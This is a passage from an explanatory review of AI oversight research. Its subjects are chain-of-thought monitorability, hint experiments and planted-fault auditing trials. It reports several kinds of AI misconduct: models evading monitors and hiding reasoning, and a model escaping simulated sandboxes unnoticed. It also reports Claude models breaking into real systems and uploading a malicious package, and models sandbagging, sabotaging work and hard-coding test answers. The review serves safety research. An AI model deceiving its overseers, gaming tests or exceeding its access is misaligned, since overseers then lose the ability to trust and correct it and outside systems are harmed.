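Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7, and p̄ is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives about 93 engineers per group, or 279 for three groups. With 30 per group, as in each xSRL condition, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 35%.

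Comparing the explanation group with both of the others creates two chances of a false positive. Halving the significance threshold for each comparison to 2.5% would correct for this and raise the required sample size to 113 per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would require 388 per group even without that correction.

Engineers are expensive, so each might repair several agents. Four repairs by one engineer provide less information than four by different engineers, because a skilled engineer is likely to succeed repeatedly. If the correlation between one engineer's results were 0.3, about 45 engineers per group making four repairs each would provide roughly as much information as 93 making one each.

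If the explanation group did clearly better than the risk-score group on the new situations, that would be good evidence that reading the explanation makes agents safer. If the two groups did equally well and both beat ordinary testing, the improvement would probably come from the risk score. A tie would not completely rule out a benefit from the graph, because with 93 engineers per group and a 50% success rate in both, the 95% confidence interval would still include an advantage of up to about 14 percentage points.

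## The written reasoning of language models as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text, called a chain of thought, can run to tens of thousands of words, and a person or another program can read it while the model works. A chain of thought may help to produce the agent's decision, whereas heat maps and reasons given afterwards describe a decision already made.

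A language model's written reasoning can affect its answer because the model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in sequence before it writes the next word. A model that can't multiply 347 by 86 in one go can write down 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then read both products back and add them. If someone changes the first product to 27,860, the total will probably be 100 too high. On easy questions, the text may make no difference. For example, a model that knows the capital of France will name it regardless of what it writes first.

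*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case computation and the second rationalisation, though the written reasoning looks the same in both.

### Why the opportunity may not last

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model's written reasoning gives overseers an unusual chance to spot harmful plans before the model acts. If a task is hard enough that the model has to write out its working, an equally difficult harmful plan should also appear in the text. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, as all known oversight methods do, so they recommend using monitoring alongside other methods.

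The argument applies mainly to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. Korbak and colleagues put less trust in the reasoning an ordinary model writes when a user asks it to think aloud, because training has shaped that text, like everything else the model writes, to look helpful and harmless.

Nobody designed language models to be readable in this way, and several things could make them less readable. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists four. Developers might penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, which could teach the model to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. The reasoning might accidentally end up in the material that developers grade. New designs might let models reason internally instead of in words. Because the same network writes both the reasoning and the graded answer,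 habits it learns for one may spread to the other. The paper adds a fifth threat, which is training that rewards something other than what the designers wanted.

OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning text, but found that it had accidentally done so while training several of its models. It saw no clear loss of monitorability afterwards, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

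### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a cause and seeing whether the text names it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that favours a particular wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a professor would choose it.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to that option. As a control, ask the plain question twice to see how often it switches by chance.
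4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought mention the cue.

If the model switches its answer on 100 questions and mentions the cue in 25 of them, it has revealed the cause 25% of the time. This reverses the earlier intervention test, since the tester already knows the cause and checks the explanation against it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks, and the models gave plausible arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the cue. But these were ordinary models prompted to write out their reasoning, so the result did not settle how reasoning models would behave.

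Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. They also trained models in six settings where a hint led to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

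If a model mentions a hint in only 25% of the answers the hint sways, the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose a hint sways 20% of answers. Even if the model never mentions a hint that had no effect, a reader who sees no mention should lower the probability that the hint swayed the answer only from 20% to about 16%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that the experiment confuses leaving something out with saying something false, and that a text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a large computation has to omit most of it. This is a fair defence of the text as a description, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know about the omitted cause. The problem also arises without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak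 and colleagues (2026) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time.

Training models to mention the hints that swayed them has helped only a little so far, as the mixed results from Karvonen's team showed.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

A monitor can catch misbehaviour without a complete account of the model's decision. If a model writes that it will delete the log files so that nobody notices an error, the monitor can flag the plan even if the text omits other influences on the model. Emmons and colleagues therefore argue that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching misbehaviour as it happens. Monitorability is how reliably a given observer can detect a given kind of behaviour from the material it is shown.

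The hint experiment also makes it easy for the model to leave the hint out of its written reasoning, because following a professor's opinion takes no working out. A long, harmful task, however, involves many steps, and a monitor has a chance to notice the plan at each one. If that chance were 10% per step and independent across steps, the monitor would notice a 20-step plan 88% of the time. The chances may well not be independent, since a model that describes its task as harmless at one step will probably do so at the next.

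OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, used three kinds of test. The first changes the input and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model, as in the hint experiment. The second checks whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, for example whether it used a certain theorem. The third checks whether the monitor can tell if the result has some property, such as a hidden fault. A monitor could do well on the third kind and badly on the first.

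Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled to evade monitors when they needed written reasoning to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) qualifies that finding. It proposes replacing the categories "necessary" and "unnecessary" with several levels of necessity, and testing each level against each kind of question a monitor might have to answer. For example, a model may need to write down its arithmetic but not its reason for calculating the total.

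### Four properties and the evidence for each

If faithfulness and monitorability can come apart, evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people often run together:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any reasoning? | The text itself |
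| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Readings of internal activity, and interventions on it |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Interventions on that part |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

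Which text the observer sees also matters. Some companies publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Li and colleagues point out that a summary may omit the hesitations and corrections that would show how sure the model was. A polished explanation for users can differ even more from the original reasoning. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues used open models whose full reasoning they could read.

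#### A monitor that failed with everything in front of it

In the first study, three models analysed pieces of code to determine whether each had a security flaw. The researchers first looked for signs that the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-14B, matched its internal activity. Probes used that activity to detect whether the text contained steps such as identifying a flaw, and scored 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But simple classifiers given only the words did about as well, so the probes may just have detected what the model was reading.

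An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. Removing the pattern of activity linked to identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random patterns were removed. However, only 36 of the 59 pairs of answers were clear enough to compare, and the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). This suggests that the pattern affects the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning is faithful.

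The researchers then tested monitorability. A jury of three language models judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so missing information could not explain its errors. The researchers compared its verdicts with labels from human experts.

| Model that wrote the analyses | Jury chose the right label of three | Jury was right about "correct" or "not correct" | Score for always answering "correct" |
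|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 42% | 66% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 74% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 55% | 66% | 62% |

Across the three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect". In one case, it unanimously accepted a model's claim that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The claim was false because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. When the researchers told the jury to quote evidence from the code, it became too strict and called almost nothing correct.

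The jury would work better as an alarm than the figure of 4 in 34 suggests, because it labelled another 27 of the 34 "partially correct", which would still send them to a human for checking. If both lower labels count as a warning, the jury flagged 59 of the 69 flawed analyses, but also 44 of the 102 sound ones. It was therefore about four times as likely to approve a sound analysis as a flawed one. If an analysis had a 10% chance of being flawed, approval would lower that chance to a little under 3%. That is useful, but much weaker evidence than a reader might expect from a jury that had the reference answer.

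The test was also hard, because the researchers deliberately included many cases that monitors tend to get wrong. A jury drawn from three different companies did better at separating correct analyses from the rest. The task was not hopeless, since two people who judged the same analyses agreed moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. The failure provides little evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful, because an analysis can be judged against a reference answer whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

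#### A monitor that succeeded without needing the reasoning

In the second study, a hint experiment, DeepSeek-14B answered 398 questions in several versions, one of which said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without this hint but chose the professor's option with it. For example, when asked what Jerusalem meant to Pope Urban II, it switched from the right answer, pilgrimage, to trade routes. It did not switch when the prompt presented trade routes as the user's own opinion.

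A monitor was then given 11 of these cases and 11 in which the model had not followed the hint, and it classified all 22 correctly. But it also had the answer key, and the model's answer was wrong in exactly the cases where the hint had swayed it. A rule that used only the final answer and the key would also have scored 22 out of 22, so the experiment gives no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor.

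The monitor's success also did not show that anyone understood the behaviour. The researchers copied internal activity from runs without the hint into runs with it, looking for a part of the network where this would undo the professor's influence. In seven tests, they found no part where the copying reliably did this more in swayed cases than in the others. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

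The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the 30 cases that the researchers could label clearly. In 21 of those cases the model had kept its original answer, so comparing this figure with the 25% and 39% that Chen's team reported does not show that models now disclose such influences more often.

#### The licensing statement

To stop people from overstating such results, Li and colleagues propose that every claim about reasoning text come with a short "licensing statement". It names the property claimed, the material the researchers examined, and each link between the model and the monitor's verdict. Each link is supported by a test, tested but unsupported, or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

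Their example is a university that wants to know whether its tutoring assistant gives way to false claims of authority:

| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its reasoning | Tested, unsupported | Mentions of the professor did not track the effect of the interventions |
| From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed | Nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed |
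| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor | Tested, supported | 22 of 22 cases correct |

On this evidence, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested. It may treat the answers as based on the stated reasoning only if someone tests whether they are. It may not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

Even the conclusion the study supports is narrower than it sounds. The monitor had the answer key, and the study doesn't show how well it would work without one. A university with a key for every question can find wrong answers without a monitor. The statement makes this limit easy to notice because it has to list what the monitor saw. It complements the five-part template given earlier, which records what would refute a claim but not which links in the reasoning anyone has checked.

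Li and colleagues agree that imperfect monitoring is still useful, and ask only that people report which monitor was useful for what. Stronger models will probably make better monitors, but once a monitor outperforms people, testers can no longer certify it by checking whether it agrees with them. They would need another way to establish the truth, such as running the code to see whether the supposed flaw can be exploited.

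### Reasoning that models no longer write down

All of this assumes that the model writes out its reasoning. Korbak's team bases its case on models needing to write in order to do hard tasks, but models can do increasingly hard tasks without writing.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes more than twenty ways in which oversight of AI systems could get worse. It draws on 25 interviews with experts. According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, current oversight methods largely work on current systems, but they depend on features that developers may not keep, and newer methods are not ready to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely inside their networks will become the norm, and about whether monitoring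 only a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

By December, UK AISI had measured how monitorable models are. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

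凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this research, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

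Forty minutes of competition mathematics shifts the level of difficulty above which a model has to write out its reasoning, and a monitor can count on seeing reasoning only for tasks above that level. The figure does not convert neatly into a length of harmful plan, however.

The institute also tested how well a monitor does when it sees only a model's actions. Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Watching actions is therefore still useful,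 but it does not fully make up for missing reasoning.

OpenAI expects a similar trend. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, assessed monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text, the basic skill that language models learn first, were also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes to the network's design also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

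The second finding is less comforting than OpenAI's March 2026 report, which found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and became worse at it with more training after the initial stage. The November study rightly calls both measures imperfect. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may still do so, and a model that can hide something when asked may never do so unasked. The study still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

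If better prediction of text is one of the causes, developers can't avoid the problem just by keeping monitors out of training, but they may be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for retaining information about what the model goes on to do. The method restored much of the monitorability of models that the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, and it improved ordinary models on three tests. The experts in the institute's May report also disagreed about whether such training carries over to real use.

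In the meantime, outsiders depend on developers' reports. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 2025 paper by Korbak's team, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and publishing an indicator for each. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down.

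### What the reasoning showed after Anthropic's incidents

Investigators can also read a chain of thought after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' instructions said that they were in an exercise without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

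The models wrote out their reasoning throughout many hours of work, and in it they regularly described the internet as a simulation. In its July report, Anthropic took this more or less at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

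In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. To check the model's account, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the evidence. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. In one step, it wrote that a security check looked like the real internet. In the next, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation.

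The investigators also ran something close to the intervention test described earlier. If the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the target was real should have changed its actions. They added such signs and replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload. The model now wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped taking that route only when a statement said outright that the target was on the public internet. So the belief had some influence, but the doubts the model wrote down made little difference to what it did.

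The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth came out differently:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened when investigators changed the evidence or the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Signs of a real target changed what it wrote but not what it did |
| An internal research model | Part of a simulated copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped | With a statement in its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped in every replay; with one that the target was simulated, it never stopped |
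| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that the exercise allowed it to attack | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |

The research model's written reasoning evidently helped determine its actions, as Korbak's team would hope. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, the kind of admission a monitor needs. Mythos 5's reasoning accurately recorded its plan but was a poor guide to what would have stopped it.

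Asking the models questions afterwards was less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. The investigators also read its internal activity with a natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools that had failed to help observers in the tests by Karvonen's team. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can include fabrications. It found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading. Anthropic says it still trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

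Without the reasoning, investigators would have known what the models did but would have had far less idea which explanations to test. However, the reasoning also undermined monitoring in one case. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records, those that read the reasoning after the event caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. As a precaution, a second monitor could judge the actions without seeing the model's account of them, although the sandbox results suggest that it would miss some harmful actions too.

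## Trials on models with faults planted in advance

After the break-ins, Anthropic's investigators knew what their models had done, so they could compare each model's account with its actions. Someone who examines a new model before release usually doesn't know whether it has a fault. If an explanation method finds nothing, the examiner can't tell from that result whether the model is sound or the method missed a fault.

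A planted-fault trial gets round this by using models whose faults somebody already knows:

1. One team trains some models to have a fault and others to be free of it, then checks that the training worked.
2. A second team investigates the models with the explanation method, without knowing which are faulty or how many.
3. A third team, as a control, investigates the same models for the same length of time without the method.
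4. A referee compares both teams' verdicts with the truth, and counts missed faults and false alarms separately.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a method finds the fault in 18 of 20 faulty models and wrongly flags 2 of 20 clean ones. It therefore gives a clean report to 2 faulty models and 18 clean ones, and the likelihood ratio for a clean report is:

(2 ÷ 20) ÷ (18 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

A faulty model is about one ninth as likely as a clean one to get a clean report. (Unlike the earlier ratio, this one has faulty models in the numerator, so a smaller number is better.) If 10% of such models are faulty, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to about 1.2%. A flag raises the chance to only 50%, because clean models are nine times as common and so produce as many flags as faulty ones.

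Forty models are too few to estimate these figures precisely. At 95% confidence, a method that misses 2 faults out of 20 could have a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%, and the likelihood ratio could be from about 0.03 to 0.42. If the ratio is 0.42, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only to 4.4%. Ten times as many models with the same results would narrow the ratio's range to between 0.07 and 0.17, assuming the 200 faults were all separate.

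### Image classifiers that rely on a hidden cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue that the user doesn't already suspect. One network judged the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every training image from one age group, so that the network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They also trained networks on images with added stripes or a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

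To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if it switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then made heat maps with four methods and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty networks' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag could have seen it highlighted. But the maps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. With dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored higher for normal networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71), so a bright tag on one of those maps was not evidence that the network relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background, no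 method scored above 0.35 on any task.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, three of the methods gave only weakly similar maps for faulty and normal networks (0.32 to 0.42). This difference may not be a useful warning, because separately trained networks may differ for many harmless reasons and a reviewer seldom has a fault-free copy for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may reveal unsuspected cues.

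Adebayo's team also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag. The user supplies example images of the concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but only when someone thought to test for them. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the faults.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

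| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for an unsuspected cue. The medians are slightly more favorable to the methods, because heat maps and concept tests lowered unwarned participants' rating of the faulty model but not of the normal one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it indicates that a participant was undecided, not that they had found the fault.

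### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Investigators of a language model have far more possible faults to consider than the users in that study, because a language model does thousands of jobs and the image classifier they had to judge does only one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The objective was to give whatever answers would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

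*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it partly by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active.

This is some of the best evidence that reading a model's internal activity can lead people to a fault they had no reason to suspect. But it concerns only one fault in one model. The teams also had no models without a planted fault to examine, so nobody knows how often they would have raised a false alarm.

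People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun with AI investigators. A single investigator solved it 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. The internal tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigators, so these success rates may be inflated. Outside reviewers may also lack access to the training data.

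### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* covers many more faults. Sheshadri's team trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

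Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many plain-text passages for the model under investigation to continue, and did not examine that model's internals.

The benefit of tools that read or alter a model's internal activity depended on how the team had trained the models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. In both groups, when the team had used a more effective method of training the models not to confess, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

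Some tools did much better on particular models than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The success rate was 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, but 15 of 16 with each of two tools that didn't read the model's internal activity.

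In other cases the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A trial that scored only the tool's output would miss it, because the investigator failed rather than the explanation. Some tools also misled the investigator. Adjusting a model's activity to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

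All 56 models were faulty, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The ten guesses also make the success rate hard to interpret. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could name ten of them without looking at any model and be right 71% of the time. The investigator had to think up its own guesses, but the scoring didn't penalise it for the nine or ten that were wrong. The success rates are useful for comparing tools, but nobody can calculate from them how much a clean report should raise confidence that a model has no fault.

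### Trials that included clean models

Two smaller trials did include clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran to test ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared the models and another investigated them, first in a practice round and then in a harder main round. The main round had two stages with the same five models, and the investigators could use more methods in the second.

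Anthropic ran the other trial, which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two models without that training. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using the automated auditor that Anthropic runs before releasing its models.

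| Trial | Faulty models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, practice round | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, main round, first stage | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, main round, second stage | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sabotage, researcher with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

After the first stage of the main round, the institute's investigators wrote that they were confident only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. They had put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each clean model, although they may have exaggerated because they needed firm verdicts to win under the rules. Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how well the methods work in general.

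The difference in false alarms between the rounds is still instructive. In the main round, the team preparing the models had given two of the three clean ones harmless oddities, such as switching between languages while reasoning. Taylor's team conclude that false alarms are much easier to avoid when clean models lack such oddities. Real models have many of them, so a trial that uses only clean models without oddities is likely to make a method look better than it is.

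A researcher tossing a coin for each model would match Anthropic's perfect score only 1 time in 32. However, the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and the researcher found plain acts of sabotage by each of them by reading records of their behaviour, not explanations of it. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three. It had flagged damning examples from the other two, but these were obscured by the averages and summary of about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

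### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these results come from deliberately planted faults, and how the faults were planted may matter as much as the method being tested. Szablewski's team planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that use the models' internal activity.

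The same quirk could be easy or hard to find depending on how the model had learned it, and the training method that made it easiest to find varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. One of the seven methods blended the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. The quirk was often harder to find in those models, and usually harder still in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another quirky model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current models with planted faults are doubtful stand-ins for models with natural ones.

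Planting a fault can also make it unnaturally hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. The training had made the models worse at general conversation and made their reasoning on unrelated problems easy to distinguish from the original model's. When Wang's team retrained the models with a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity got better at revealing the rule, most of all in the models that had regained the most general ability.

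The type of fault mattered too. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in versions of one language model and had an AI investigator examine 163 of them. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the investigator find the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding the age bias. Without such tools, the investigator tended to succeed more often when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79).

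A method's success rate on natural faults could therefore be higher or lower than its rate on planted ones. The closest thing to a direct comparison is discouraging. Karvonen's team tested internal tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted, and the tools added nothing, although tools of the same kinds had helped in some of these trials. Deliberate sandbagging might be an exception. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, which could make it easier to detect than the models in the trial. Taylor's team add that it could also be harder to detect if it adapted to the investigation.

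If the method that missed 10% of planted faults missed 40% of natural ones, with the same rate of false alarms, the likelihood ratio for a clean report would rise from 0.11 to 0.44. A clean report would then lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 4.7%, instead of 1.2%.

### A more realistic trial

One improvement would be to plant the cause of a fault and let training produce the fault itself. Adebayo's team did this with the hospital tags, and Langosco's team did it with the coin that was always at the right-hand end. The faults arose as natural ones would, yet the researchers knew where to look for them. Models trained with the same coincidence that did not come to rely on it would make good clean models, because they would share the faulty models' training history.

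Wang's team propose checks that would suit any trial with planted faults. The model should show the fault only when it is supposed to. It should keep the original model's general abilities, and its reasoning and internal activity on unrelated tasks should look ordinary. The trial should also include some faults that appear only rarely, and it should use several training methods, since a result from one may not hold for another.

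Developers could also test methods on faults that arose unintentionally in their own models. They could give investigators an old version of a model that had a serious fault nobody had yet discovered, together with versions from after the repair. Human investigators would need to have never heard of the fault, and AI investigators would need to have finished training before anyone wrote about it. These trials would cover only faults that somebody eventually found, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

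## Explanations that come with a proof

A method that scores perfectly in a planted-fault trial may still miss other faults. A proof can rule out a fault in every situation within a stated range, however rare, so it still holds if the distribution shifts within that range. A proof about a readable object, such as a decision tree, holds for the agent if that object is the policy that chooses the agent's actions. If the object only imitates the policy, the proof covers only the imitation, and the agent may still do harm wherever the two differ.

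### Trees that replace the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree and then uses the tree as the policy. The tree first learns from the network's moves. Then the tree plays, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation the tree reached, and a new tree learns from all the examples so far. After many rounds, the researchers keep the best tree. Training gives more weight to situations where a bad move would cost the most:

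weight of s = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)
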